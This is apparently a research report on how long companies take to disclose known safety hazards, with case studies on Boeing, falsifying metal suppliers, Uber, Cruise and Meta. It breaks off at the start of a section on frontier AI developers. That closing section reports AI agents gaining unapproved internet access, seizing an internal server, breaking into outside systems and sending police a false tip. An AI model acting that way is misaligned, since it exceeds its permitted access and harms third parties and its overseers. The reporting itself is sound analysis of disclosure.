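The 737 MAX was supposed to warn pilots when its two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. In August 2017, three months after airlines began flying it, Boeing discovered that the alert worked only if the buyer had paid for an optional display. More than 80 percent of the aircraft lacked that display.

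An internal review concluded that the fault did not affect safety, and Boeing postponed the repair until 2020 with the agreement of an authorised representative. In October 2017 one employee argued for a bulletin to tell pilots "what they may be missing". Boeing drafted a notice to airlines but never sent it. The software supplier, Collins Aerospace, wrongly believed that Boeing had told the airlines.

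In August 2018 Boeing gave Lion Air a manual that described the alert as working. By the time a Lion Air aircraft crashed that October, about 200 aircraft had the fault. Boeing informed the FAA after the crash, and the public learned of the fault from news reports in late April 2019.

Boeing said that the alert gave pilots only supplementary information and that its senior leaders had not known about the fault before the crash. The FAA concluded in February 2019 that the missing alert was not an unsafe condition, so an earlier disclosure might not have led it to ground any aircraft. But the alert was part of the approved design, and the FAA's acting administrator wrote that Boeing therefore had to deliver it in working order. Indonesian investigators found that its absence had left the Lion Air crew less aware of what was happening. Muilenburg told Congress that Boeing had made a mistake.

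### A manager's warnings

Ed Pierson was a senior manager at the factory in Renton, Washington, where Boeing assembled the 737. On 9 June 2018 he e-mailed Scott Campbell, the head of the 737 program, to warn that exhausted employees under schedule pressure were bypassing established procedures. He recommended stopping the production line.

Campbell replied the next morning that quality came before schedule, but Pierson waited more than five weeks for a meeting. Pierson later testified that he told Campbell the military would halt operations in such conditions, and that Campbell answered, "The military is not a profit-making organization." Boeing continued to increase production, and Pierson retired in August.

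After the first crash, Pierson wrote to Muilenburg and spoke to a company lawyer. In February 2019 he wrote to every member of Boeing's board, asking them to pass his concerns to accident investigators and the FAA. He received no reply. The second crash came less than three weeks later. He and his lawyers then wrote to the FAA, the accident investigators and the transportation secretary, and he testified publicly in December 2019. The FAA took five months to arrange an interview with him.

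Muilenburg said Boeing had added quality checks and reviewed Pierson's concerns, but acknowledged that it had not slowed production in response to the 2018 warnings. The committee found no evidence that the production problems Pierson identified contributed to either crash.

Some of those problems had become public before the first crash. In September 2018 the *Seattle Times* reported that the factory was about 31,000 jobs behind schedule, and quoted a worker who described "total chaos". Despite this publicity, Boeing did not cut production until April 2019.

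| Concern | Known inside Boeing | Disclosed | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test pilot's slow response to MCAS | November 2012 | October 2019, public | Congressional investigation |
| Plan to present MCAS as an addition to an old system | May 2013 | By September 2020, public | Congressional investigation |
| More powerful MCAS | March 2016 | After October 2018, to the FAA officials who had approved its removal from the manual | Inquiries after the first crash |
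| Sensor-disagreement alert not working | August 2017 | After the October 2018 crash, FAA; April 2019, public | Company disclosure, then news reports |
| Pierson's warning about production | June 2018 | After March 2019, FAA; December 2019, public | Employee's letters and testimony |

None of these disclosures came before the first crash. But investigators found most of these concerns by searching the history of an aircraft that had crashed. Because of this selection bias, the cases do not show that safety concerns at Boeing never reached regulators or the public.

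### What the FAA kept to itself

The FAA also withheld information from the public. In November 2018 it drafted a reference to MCAS for its emergency notice to pilots, then deleted the reference. The following month it estimated that, without a repair to MCAS, the fleet could suffer 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, killing more than 2,900 people. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the repair. The estimate became public at a congressional hearing a year later.

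FAA employees, too, had doubts about reporting problems. In a February 2020 draft survey of the agency's aviation safety staff, 49 percent of respondents believed that it would not address safety concerns, and 34 percent cited fear of retribution as one reason employees do not report them. A Boeing engineer who reported a hazard to the FAA might therefore have relied on an official who was also reluctant to pass it on.

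### Reports after the door-plug accident

On 5 January 2024, a panel covering an unused exit blew off a 737 MAX flown by Alaska Airlines. Boeing told employees that the cause was "a quality escape that occurred in our factory".

The following month, an expert panel published its review of Boeing's safety culture for the FAA. The panel found a disconnect between senior leaders and frontline employees over safety culture, as a senator recounted at a U.S. Senate hearing. Five years after the second crash, employees interviewed by the panel still questioned whether Boeing's reporting systems would protect them from retaliation.

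Reports nevertheless rose sharply after the accident, both to Boeing's internal tip line (Fox Business, *Boeing's tip line submissions were up 500% on the year*, 2024) and to the FAA (Bloomberg, *Boeing Whistleblower Tips to FAA Soar Since Door Panel Blowout*, 2024).

| Channel | Before the accident | After the accident | Change in rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Speak Up", Boeing's internal portal | First quarter of 2023 | First quarter of 2024 | More than 6 times as high |
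| Whistleblower reports to the FAA | 11 in all of 2023 | 126 from 5 January to the end of May 2024 | About 28 times as high |

Boeing reported the increase in submissions to its portal as a percentage and did not give the number of submissions. Boeing vice president Lisa Fahl said the portal had received as many submissions in January and February 2024 as in all of 2023, according to SupplyChainBrain's *Number of Boeing Workers Using Service to Report Safety Concerns Skyrockets* (2024). That also implies a sixfold increase in the monthly rate.

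The 2023 figure for reports to the FAA is low compared with how often American employees in general report misconduct. Boeing's commercial aircraft division employs about 48,000 people, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Aviation Administration Oversight of Boeing*. If they saw misconduct and reported it outside the company at the rates in the Ethics Resource Center's survey of American employees, about 2,500 would do so in a year. Most would be reporting misconduct unrelated to safety, often to someone other than the FAA, but the gap is still very large.

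### More hazards or more reporting?

Boeing's factories almost certainly did not become 28 times more dangerous in January 2024. The company slowed production after the accident, and the FAA capped its output. Boeing attributes the rise in internal reports to its promotion of Speak Up. That is plausible, but it doesn't explain why reports to the FAA grew even faster. Employees may have gone to the FAA because they thought it would now listen, or because they did not trust the internal portal.

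The increase gives a very rough estimate of how much went unreported before, by the method finance researchers applied to Arthur Andersen's clients. At the 2024 rate, the FAA would have received about 311 reports in a year. If there were as many concerns in 2023, and each report described a different one, 11 out of 311, or 3.5 percent, had reached the agency that way.

The true share could be much higher, because employees may have been reporting concerns from many earlier years. Suppose 61 concerns arose each year, and employees reported 11 to the FAA and held back 50. After five years, they would have held back 250. If the accident then prompted them to report half of those, the FAA would receive 125 reports within months, even though 18 percent of concerns had been reaching it all along. Some employees probably did report old concerns. In March 2024, the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on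 Investigations (2024) opened an inquiry after whistleblowers alleged shortcuts in assembling the 787 and 777, neither of which was the model in the accident.

Several employees may also have reported the same hazard, or reported minor problems they would previously have ignored. Whistleblower Network News' *Report Details FAA's "Overwhelmed System" for Airline Safety Whistleblowers* describes a *Seattle Times* analysis of 728 whistleblower complaints made to the FAA from 2020 to 2023. More than 90 percent of the safety complaints ended without the agency finding a violation.

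That is a poor measure of how many complaints described a real hazard. If an employee had told the FAA about the slow simulator test in 2013, the agency might also have found no violation, since Boeing says no rule required it to share the result.

Enforcement figures suggest that closer scrutiny found some real problems. In August 2024, an FAA official said the agency had 16 pending enforcement cases against Boeing, half of them opened since the accident, according to Fortune (2024). Some of these cases may have come from the FAA's own inspections. The best explanation for most of the increase in reports is that a larger share of concerns surfaced, but the figures do not show how much of the increase involved serious hazards.

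Boeing denied that employees had reason to fear speaking up. Its chief executive, Dave Calhoun, said in Fox Business' *Boeing employees' safety, quality concerns surge dramatically in wake of incidents* that the company's policies "strictly prohibit retaliation of any kind". Calhoun was on the board when Pierson wrote to its members in 2019.

Boeing employees who acted as the regulator's representatives still faced pressure at the time of the accident. In September 2025 the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. It alleged that a Boeing employee had pressed one of these representatives to approve a 737 MAX so that the company could deliver it on schedule, although the representative had found that the aircraft did not meet the standards. Later that month the FAA began letting Boeing issue final safety certificates for some 737 MAX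 and 787 aircraft again, with Boeing and the FAA's own inspectors issuing them in alternate weeks.

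## Aerospace suppliers that falsified test results

Aircraft and rocket makers buy much of their metal from suppliers that test it themselves and send a certificate with each order. Some suppliers have altered failing results so that the certificate showed a pass. In the four main cases below, investigators worked out roughly when this began. Whoever alters a failing result knows the metal failed, so the length of the scheme is roughly the delay before disclosure.

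Sapa Profiles and Kobe Steel sold metal for rockets or aircraft. Bradken made steel for submarines, and the IHI subsidiary made engines for use on ships and on land. All four let their customers rely on test results that staff had changed.

### Sapa Profiles and two lost satellites

In Portland, Oregon, Sapa made aluminium extrusions, which are shapes formed by pushing metal through a die. Its laboratory pulled samples apart to measure their strength. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2019), Sapa's parent company admitted that staff had altered the results. From 1996 to about 2006, the manager of one plant and others altered about 2,000 results by hand, for example by turning a 1 into a 7. At the main plant, the laboratory supervisor, Dennis Balius, and his technicians changed at least 4,126 results on the computer system between about 2003 and 2015.

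Two employees objected. Near the end of the handwritten scheme, one of them found the altered forms in a filing cabinet and told Balius, who was altering results himself. A few months later the same employee told the quality manager, who replied that new software would soon make the handwritten changes impossible. In July 2014 a laboratory technician e-mailed the main plant's manager to say that quality managers had ordered tests to be faked. The technician expected to be fired if those managers saw the message. The plant manager told the quality manager to speak to the technician, and the falsification continued.

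An investigation by NASA, a customer, ended the falsification at Sapa. NASA had lost two science satellites, in 2009 and 2011, when the protective shell around each failed to separate from the rocket. Its inspector general subpoenaed Sapa in April 2013. The company first handed over black-and-white scans, which hid that the plant manager, who was colour-blind, had sometimes made changes in a different colour of ink. Investigators asked for the originals in 2014, and Sapa's lawyers then noticed the changes. Balius and the main plant's manager did not tell those lawyers about the computer scheme, which ran until the summer of 2015. Sapa publicly admitted the falsification that November, according to S&P Global (2015).

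NASA blames Sapa's metal for both failures, which cost more than $700 million. The evidence is indirect, since NASA's accident board had no wreckage from the second launch to examine. Metal from a 2007 order failed NASA's tests, although its certificate showed a pass. Nobody has recovered the original results to check whether Sapa's staff changed them. Sapa disputes NASA's conclusion.

Sapa and its parent agreed to pay $46 million, and a judge sentenced Balius to three years in prison, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Company Agrees to $46 Million Penalty for Falsifying Test Results*. The orders with falsified results had earned the company about $1.8 million in profit.

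### Bradken and the submarine steel

Bradken's foundry in Tacoma, Washington, was the US Navy's leading supplier of high-strength steel castings for submarines. Its director of metallurgy, Elaine Thomas, falsified test results for more than 240 batches of castings over 32 years. These were about half of the foundry's castings for the Navy (U.S. Department of Justice, *Former lab director sentenced to prison for falsifying results of steel testing*, 2022). Many of the tests measured toughness at −100°F (−73°C). Thomas told an investigator that this may have seemed "a stupid requirement" (Johnson, *Feds*, 2020).

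Prosecutors found no evidence that Bradken's managers knew before May 2017 that Thomas had falsified test results. The foundry changed owners in 2007 and again in 2008, when Bradken bought it, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement*. Thomas falsified results for at least 50 batches after Bradken's purchase.

The fraud came to light when a metallurgist preparing to take over from Thomas noticed suspicious results. Bradken told the Navy about the altered records but then suggested that they were not the result of fraud. It later admitted that this had hindered the Navy's efforts to deal with the risk, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Bradken Inc. pays $10.8 million to settle False Claims Act allegations* (2020). The public announcement came three years after the discovery.

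Bradken paid $10.9 million, less than the nearly $14 million the Navy had spent by 2022 assessing the steel in 30 submarines. A judge sentenced Thomas to 30 months in prison. Prosecutors did not allege that any part had failed.

### Kobe Steel's managers

Staff at the Japanese company Kobe Steel changed inspection data for metal that did not meet customers' specifications and invented results for measurements they had never taken. The products included aluminium parts for aircraft, trains and cars. An outside inquiry dated the misconduct to the 1970s and found that more than 40 managers had known about it, according to Insurance Journal (2018).

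Kobe Steel (2018) found that two former executives had taken part in falsifying test results before their promotion and did nothing to stop it afterwards. Two others had learned of it while working at the plants and did not tell their superior. Another found out in April 2017 and decided to phase out the substandard products.

The company had operated a whistleblowing system since 2003. Many managers still kept quiet for a long time, which suggests that they did not make that decision independently.

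An internal audit exposed the falsification at Kobe Steel. After an affiliate broke a law on industrial standards in 2016, the group widened its audits and began comparing test reports with the raw data, according to its *Report on investigation into the causes* (2017). In August 2017 it told every business to check a year of shipments. The aluminium and copper business started early and found falsified data by the end of that month. Kobe Steel began telling customers in September and announced the problem publicly on 8 October.

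Staff at one plant interfered with the company's search, so the company handed the investigation to outside lawyers. It had counted 525 affected customers, and the lawyers added 163, including a few from cases the company already suspected.

A Tokyo court fined Kobe Steel ¥100 million, about $898,000 (The Japan Times, 2019). The case covered about 300 false certificates issued over one year, although prosecutors said the practice had lasted more than 40 years. The chief executive resigned (KSL, *Kobe Steel chief steps down over massive fake data scandal*).

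### IHI and the other engine makers

Staff at IHI Power Systems, a subsidiary of the Japanese engineering group IHI, altered fuel consumption figures from engine tests. The practice began in the 1980s at one plant and in 2001 at another, according to The Maritime Executive's *Whistleblower Reveals Japanese Engine Manufacturer Faked Fuel Data* (2024). Nordot puts the number of affected engines at 4,361 since 2003, of which 2,058 did not meet the contract and about 2,300 did.

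The falsification had gone on for decades. An employee reported it in late February 2024, according to Marine Industry News. The company checked the original measurements and disclosed the problem to the government and the public on 24 April.

The false figures could also hide excess pollution, because the emission tests used fuel consumption data. When IHI recalculated emissions from the original data, 6 of 1,980 ship engines sold in Japan exceeded the limit, according to the Ministry of Land, Infrastructure, Transport and Tourism's *株式会社 IHI 原動機による舶用エンジンの燃料消費率に関するデータ改ざん事案の追加報告について* (2024). The ministry temporarily stopped issuing pollution certificates for the company's engines.

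IHI's admission prompted checks across the industry. The Maritime Executive reports that Hitachi Zosen and a related company, IMEX, found more than 1,350 altered test records going back to 1999. Kawasaki Heavy Industries found altered data for 673 of the 674 engines it examined, according to iMarine News. The government told the 18 other marine engine makers to investigate themselves, and they reported no misconduct, according to the Ministry of Land, Infrastructure, Transport and Tourism's *舶用エンジンメーカーの不適切事案と国土交通省が講じた措置*.

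At least 4 of Japan's 22 ship-engine makers (18 percent) falsified data, and government inspectors caught none of them. An employee's report exposed the first and probably led to the discovery of the other three.

The true number could be higher. Eight of the 18 makers found "transcription errors" in their data but denied fraud, according to Lloyd's List's *Japanese engine manufacturers concede 'transcription errors' but rule out data fraud*. The government also conducted its survey without compulsory powers, as the Ministry of Land, Infrastructure, Transport and Tourism's *舶用エンジンにおけるNOx放出量確認試験の適切な実施に係る検討会とりまとめ 概要* acknowledges. Internal investigations at Sapa and Kobe Steel initially missed some of the falsification, so a company's own finding that it has no problem is weak evidence.

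After Kawasaki's first search, a committee of outside lawyers found in June 2025 that the company might also have falsified fuel data for engines in Japanese navy submarines, according to iMarine News (2025). Kawasaki later lost the right to bid for contracts for two and a half months, until March 2026.

### How long the falsification lasted

| Company | Began | Ended | Length | What exposed it |
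|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sapa Profiles | 1996 | 2015 | 19 years | NASA's investigation after two failed launches |
| Bradken | About 1985 | 2017 | 32 years | The metallurgist due to replace Thomas |
| Kobe Steel | 1970s | 2017 | About 40 years or more | Internal audit |
| IHI, first plant | 1980s | 2024 | 35 to 44 years | Employee's internal report |
| IHI, second plant | 2001 | 2024 | 23 years | Employee's internal report |
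| Hitachi Zosen | 1999 | 2024 | 25 years | Checks after IHI's admission |

In the study of Arthur Andersen's clients and other large companies, exposed accounting frauds lasted about twenty months on average. Even the shortest of the suppliers' schemes lasted more than ten times as long. Some of the schemes' start dates are only the earliest that investigators could establish, so the falsification may have begun earlier.

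The table can't show how long such schemes usually last, partly because it leaves out those that are still hidden. Suppose companies had started new schemes at a steady rate for fifty years, and each scheme had a 3 percent chance of exposure per year. Schemes would last 33 years on average before being exposed. But by the end of the fifty years, only 48 percent would have been exposed, and those would have lasted an average of 13 years.

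Short schemes are also missing, which makes the average too long. A new laboratory manager may notice a few altered results, stop the practice and tell nobody outside the company. If 80 of 100 schemes ended quietly after two years and the other 20 became scandals after thirty, the average would be 7.6 years for all 100 but thirty for the scandals alone.

Nobody knows which bias is larger. The cases show that falsification can last for decades even when dozens of people know about it, and that one person can keep it going that long.

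### Why it lasts

Customers see a supplier's test certificate but rarely the test itself. NASA says it can't retest every component, so it pays suppliers to test and certify some of them. Visits to the supplier may do little to expose falsified tests. Balius had technicians run the testing machine faster than the standard allowed and slow it down before customers or auditors arrived. Japan's transport ministry similarly found that engine makers had falsified data where its inspectors were not checking.

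The companies often still had the true results. Sapa had kept the altered forms, and investigators could compare internal records at Bradken, Kobe Steel and IHI with what customers had received. Anyone with access to the raw records could have found much of the falsification years earlier.

Safety margins also make falsified test results harder to detect. Engineers usually specify stronger metal than a part needs in normal use, so a substandard part may work for years. Submarine steel that is too brittle may show no sign of it until a collision. Some employees at Kobe Steel took the lack of complaints as proof that customers were satisfied, and came to think that the specifications didn't matter. Because of these margins, some of the parts with falsified results may have posed little danger, but customers could not judge that without the real data.

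Some of the Kobe Steel products with falsified data may have met the customer's specification. Some plants had set internal standards stricter than their customers' and barred staff from shipping products that failed the internal standards. Staff falsified the data instead of asking managers to change the rule.

New employees learn to falsify results as part of the job. Balius wrote instructions for correcting typing errors in test records, and the laboratory used them to teach new technicians how to alter failing results. At Kobe Steel, people who had falsified data rose to supervise others who did the same. Bradken's fraud depended mainly on one person, and it was discovered when someone else prepared to take over the work.

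Falsification also becomes harder to stop over time. At Kobe Steel, the affected products came to make up several percent of annual sales, and the company acknowledged that this made it difficult to come forward. Some staff tried to negotiate looser specifications, but few customers would relax terms they had already agreed to. A manager who inherited the problem had to either keep approving false certificates or expose years of them, including those signed by colleagues and superiors.

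## Technology companies: concealed breaches and unpublished research

There is less evidence on technology companies than on the other industries. American drug makers have to report serious adverse events to a regulator, but software companies have mostly had no duty to report harm they knew their products were causing. The main exceptions are laws on stolen personal data and a few safety rules, such as the duty to report crashes of self-driving cars. Most of the available figures are therefore about data breaches. For other hazards there are only individual cases, which can't show how often concerns reach regulators or the public.

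### How long companies take to disclose a breach

The research firm Audit Analytics found that listed companies took an average of 53 days to disclose a breach after discovering it, with a median of 37 days, according to the blogger Dissent (2021) in *Cyber Breach Disclosures Still Take More Than a Month*. The average over ten years was 67 days. *How to accelerate breach notification timeframes*, from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, gives shorter times for a different set of incidents. Most of those notices went out within three weeks of discovery, and just under 11 percent took more than eight weeks.

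Many American companies have no fixed deadline for telling consumers about a data breach. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Data Breach Notification Laws* (2026) found that 20 states set one of between 30 and 60 days, while the other 30 states and the District of Columbia use phrases such as "without unreasonable delay". State attorneys general increasingly treat a late notice as an offence separate from the breach, the lawyer Godfrey writes in *Delayed Breach Notifications Draw Intensifying Scrutiny from State Attorneys General* (2026).

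These delays are much shorter than those at chemical companies or aerospace suppliers, partly because the thieves also know about the breach and may sell or publish the data. But the figures leave out breaches that companies never disclosed, just as the drug and device studies leave out reports that never arrived.

### Security staff told to keep quiet

Bitdefender has surveyed security and IT staff about whether they were told to keep a breach confidential when they believed they should report it. The responses give some idea of how often breaches go unreported. Bitdefender sells security software, so it benefits when customers worry about breaches.

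| Survey | Told to keep a breach quiet | Respondents |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 42.0% | More than 400, at companies with over 1,000 employees |
| 2025 | 57.6% | More than 1,200, at companies with 500 or more employees |
| 2026 | 55.2% | Only those with a breach or incident in the past year, about half of 1,200 |

Bitdefender's Sussman (2026), in *Why Are So Many Security Professionals Keeping Breaches Quiet?*, calls the last two figures a plateau, but they may not be comparable. Bitdefender (2025) described its 57.6 percent as a share of everyone surveyed. On that basis, the 2026 figure would be about 28 percent, about half the 2025 figure. The 2023 survey also covered larger companies, so the apparent rise from 42 percent is doubtful too.

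A breach may become public even if employees are told to keep it quiet. TechRadar's *Many organizations admit to covering up data breaches* reports that in the 2023 survey, 30 percent of respondents whose firms had suffered a breach said it was not publicly disclosed. That would mean about 70 percent of breaches became public, but the figure is a share of respondents rather than breaches, and nobody checked the answers. Some of the breaches may also have been too small for the law to require disclosure.

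### Uber's payment to its hackers

In October 2016 hackers got into Uber's private account on GitHub, a site where programmers store code. They found log-in keys there and used them to download data from Uber's cloud storage, including the names and driver's licence numbers of about 600,000 people. They took the personal details of 57 million customers in all, according to Dissent (2025), in *Appellate court upholds sentence for former Uber cyber executive Joe Sullivan*.

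The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, was already investigating Uber over a similar breach in 2014. Joseph Sullivan, the company's chief security officer, had testified to the agency about its data encryption. The new breach exposed data that Uber had not encrypted. The appeal court's opinion, McKeown (2025), in *United States of America v. Joseph Sullivan*, describes what happened next:

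- Sullivan and a group of staff tracked down the hackers and paid them $100,000 to delete the data and sign a non-disclosure agreement.
- The agreement described the theft as research under Uber's "bug bounty" program, through which companies reward outsiders for finding security flaws.
- Sullivan told the chief executive, Travis Kalanick, that the hackers had signed, but did not tell Uber's general counsel.
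- He approved new statements to the FTC that Uber's stored data was encrypted.

The breach stayed hidden for over a year, roughly ten times the median delay at listed companies. It came out after Dara Khosrowshahi became Uber's chief executive in the autumn of 2017. Sullivan told him about the hack but falsely said that the hackers had not downloaded any data. When Khosrowshahi discovered the truth, he fired Sullivan and disclosed the breach. Many accounting frauds also came out after a change of management, since new managers have less to lose from exposing what happened under their predecessors.

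A jury convicted Sullivan in October 2022 of obstructing the FTC's investigation and concealing a felony (the hack). He received three years' probation and a $50,000 fine (Business Law Today, 2025). The appeals court upheld the conviction, and the Supreme Court declined to hear his case in June 2026 (U.S. Supreme Court, *Order List*, 2026).

Sullivan argued that he personally had no duty to report to the FTC. The appeals court found that accepting this argument would not have changed the verdict, because Uber accepted that it had such a duty and the jury must have found that Sullivan caused it to stay silent. An executive can therefore commit a crime by stopping a company from reporting, even if the duty to report belongs to the company. But one charge depended on an open investigation and the other on a felony by the hackers, and both conditions may be absent when an executive hides a product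 defect.

### Cruise and the twenty feet

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi ran over her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over.

More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed officials the day after the crash, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, whose findings Cruise published. The staff who gave the briefings planned to play a 45-second video of the whole crash and answer any questions, without mentioning the dragging themselves. In three of the meetings, a poor internet connection probably prevented officials from seeing the dragging clearly. San Francisco's transport, police and fire officials saw the video without interruption and asked about the dragging.

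| Recipient | What Cruise supplied | Date in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco transport, police and fire officials | Full video, played without interruption | 3 October |
| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) | Copy of the full video | 3 October |
| California Department of Motor Vehicles | Copy of the full video, on request | 13 October |
| California Public Utilities Commission | Copy of the full video, on request | 19 October |
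| NHTSA | First written report that mentioned the dragging | 3 November |

The public learned of the dragging on 6 October from *Forbes*, which had heard about it from a local politician. The disclosure delay ranged from less than a day to a month, depending on the recipient and on whether a video without an explanation counts as disclosure.

Federal rules gave Cruise one day to report the crash and ten days to file an update. It met both deadlines, but neither report mentioned the dragging, according to NHTSA's *Consent Order*. Quinn Emanuel found that a paralegal had filed the second report and that nobody had told the paralegal to add the dragging. A study of reporting times, like those done on drug and device makers, would have counted both reports as on time.

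Cruise said on 24 October that it had "proactively" given regulators the full video. Ashlyn Kong, an analyst at the utilities commission, contradicted this under oath. *Declaration of Ashlyn Kong in Support of Order to Show Cause* (2023) states that a Cruise manager did not mention the dragging of the pedestrian in a phone call on 3 October or in a meeting on 18 October, and did not offer the video in the call. Cruise employees told the law firm Quinn Emanuel that the commission had declined the video. Gordon, in *Cruise Exec Omitted Pedestrian Dragging in Summary of Self-Driving Car Incident*, revealed that a Cruise executive's e-mail to the head of the motor vehicles department had also omitted the dragging.

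Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which interviewed 88 employees and contractors but no regulators. The firm concluded that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead regulators. It blamed poor leadership, an "us versus them" attitude to officials, and a fixation on correcting press reports that Cruise's car had caused the accident. In November 2024, Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of filing a false report with intent to influence a federal investigation (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*). That admission is hard to reconcile with the firm's conclusion, although a company may accept a charge to avoid a trial.

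Cruise paid small fines: $1.5 million to NHTSA, $500,000 in the criminal case, and $112,500 to the utilities commission. Claims Journal (2024) describes the last fine as the maximum, $7,500 for each of the 15 days Cruise withheld information. Losing its permits probably hurt Cruise more. The motor vehicles department suspended them on 24 October, and Cruise then stopped driving nationwide.

As part of its settlement with NHTSA, Cruise also conducted its own review of all its earlier crash reports and added missing details to four. Those four reports covered low-speed crashes without severe injuries.

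### Facebook's research on its users

Uber and Cruise each hid a specific event, whereas Facebook's best-known case concerned survey results. Frances Haugen, a product manager, copied tens of thousands of pages of internal documents before she left the company in 2021. She gave them to the *Wall Street Journal*, which began publishing stories about them that September, and to the Securities and Exchange Commission. She told the commission that Facebook had misled its investors. She could not have taken the findings to a US safety regulator for social media because none existed.

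Some of the documents concerned Instagram, which Facebook owns. A 2019 slide stated that "we make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls". Another, from March 2020, reported that 32 percent of teenage girls said Instagram made them feel worse when they felt bad about their bodies. These findings reached the public one and a half to about two and a half years later.

Facebook replied that the *Journal* had misrepresented the research. It said some of the studies included as few as 40 teenagers. It also said that on 11 of 12 problems, such as loneliness and anxiety, more of the girls who struggled with the problem said Instagram helped than said it made things worse. Body image was the exception. Facebook also published the slides with notes pointing out that "one in three" referred only to girls who already had body image issues.

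The correction matters because if 40 percent of girls had such issues, one in three of them would be about 13 percent of all girls. That would still be a very large number of people on a service as popular as Instagram. The surveys also could not establish that Instagram caused the harm, because they asked girls what they thought it did to them and included no comparison with similar girls who didn't use it.

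Aircraft and metal suppliers usually have a physical test to rely on. A casting either meets the toughness requirement or fails it, and another laboratory can repeat the test. A harm that shows up only as a difference between percentages is easier to dispute, because someone can always ask for a larger sample or a better comparison group. The evidence from Merck's Vioxx trials was also statistical, but Merck had to share trial results with a regulator. Facebook could call its research preliminary indefinitely, and outsiders lacked the data to do a better study. The rule for American chemical companies addresses this problem by treating preliminary results as reportable.

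Haugen's case also shows how much easier it is to prove a concern when the evidence is digital. As a single employee, she could give Congress the company's own written research, whereas Ed Pierson could describe conditions in Boeing's factory but not show them directly.

### Research that Meta allegedly deleted

Digital evidence is also easy to destroy. In September 2025, six current and former employees of Meta, Facebook's parent company, alleged that it had censored, blocked and ordered the deletion of research on harm to young people, including some on its virtual reality products, according to Senator Blackburn's office's *Blackburn Leads Bipartisan Colleagues in Demanding Answers from Meta* (2025).

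Two of them, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, testified to a Senate subcommittee the next day. Savage had led research on young people's safety in virtual reality. Sattizahn had interviewed a family in Germany, and a teenage boy in the family said strangers had sexually propositioned him and a younger relative through Meta's headsets. Sattizahn's supervisor ordered the recording deleted, and the final report omitted the allegation, according to his account in PBS's *Meta whistleblowers testify on child safety research before Senate Judiciary Committee* (2025).

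Meta said that the allegations rested on a few examples "stitched together to fit a predetermined and false narrative", and that it had no blanket ban on research about children under 13. Savage (2025) quotes this reply in *Questions for the Record for Cayce Savage* and calls it untruthful. Sattizahn (2025) also calls it untruthful in *Questions for the Record for Jason Sattizahn*. Having no blanket ban would not answer the main allegation, because a company can allow research and still delete particular findings.

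If the allegations are true, they expose a weakness in the surfacing rate, which can rise when a company blocks research. Suppose a company's researchers would find ten hazards and two would leak, for a surfacing rate of 20 percent. If the company blocks the studies that would have found six of the other eight, and the same two hazards still leak, the rate rises to 50 percent, although the public has learned nothing more and the company knows less. A leak could encourage a company to block research to avoid further embarrassment.

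Legislators responded to the testimony mainly with questions. A bipartisan group of senators wrote to Meta about its review of research proposals. Senator Coons called for new legislation nearly four years after Haugen testified to the Senate (Senator Coons's office, *Senator Coons calls for passage of transparency and accountability laws*, 2025).

In March 2026 a New Mexico jury returned a verdict against Meta, and a day later a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had harmed a child, as Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026) reported. In August a group of state attorneys general took Meta to trial in Oakland, California, accusing it of designing Facebook and Instagram to encourage compulsive use by young people and of illegally collecting data from children under 13. The Irish Times' *Ex-Meta staffer testifies daughter, 14, was prey on Instagram* (2026) reported that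 penalties could reach €970 million.

The first witness, former Meta engineer Arturo Béjar, testified that chief executive Mark Zuckerberg had ignored calls to put children's safety first while publicly praising the company's safety work, according to Law360's *Zuckerberg Can't Be Trusted On Kids' Safety Online, Jury Told*. Béjar had emailed his concerns to Zuckerberg in October 2021, the day Haugen testified. The concerns became public two years later, when he took them to the press and the Senate.

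## Frontier AI developers from 2024 to 2026

Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, keep unusually full records of what goes wrong. Most of the incidents they have published involve agents, AI models that use software tools to work through a task on their own. The companies store transcripts of what many of these agents wrote and did, so a developer can hold detailed evidence of an incident without any employee having read it.

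Most of the public evidence dates from July 2026 or later. That month, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Over the next three months, OpenAI and Anthropic searched their records and disclosed incidents going back to January.

### When each incident became known

| Incident | When it happened | When someone inside knew | When those affected or a regulator heard from the company | When the public learned |
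|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft from OpenAI's staff forum | Early 2023 | By April 2023 | OpenAI did not tell law enforcement | July 2024 |
| OpenAI agents' unapproved internet access | May 2026 | About 26 May | Unclear | August 2026 |
| OpenAI agents' takeover of an internal server | 26 June to 5 July 2026 | 27 June (first alert), 5 July (takeover found) | 6 July (maker of the server software) | August 2026 |
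| Break-in at Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July 2026 | 20 July | 20 July | 16 July (break-in), 21 July (OpenAI's role) |
| Breach of an Australian Medicare portal by an OpenAI agent | June 2026 | Unclear | September | By 24 September |
| Break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | January 2026 | August | By 9 September | 9 September |
| Three other break-ins by Claude models | From April 2026 | 24 July | From 27 July | 30 July |
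| False tip to Philadelphia police by Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18 July 2026 | More than two months later | 7 October | 9 October |

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published on 26 August, gives the May, June and July dates for OpenAI's own systems and Hugging Face. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and its 9 September follow-up give the dates for the four Claude break-ins.

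An incident can stay hidden because nobody noticed it, because someone noticed but the people who could act did not hear of it, or because the company knew and kept quiet. The surfacing rate covers only hazards known inside the firm, so an incident that nobody noticed does not lower it.

### Incidents that nobody noticed

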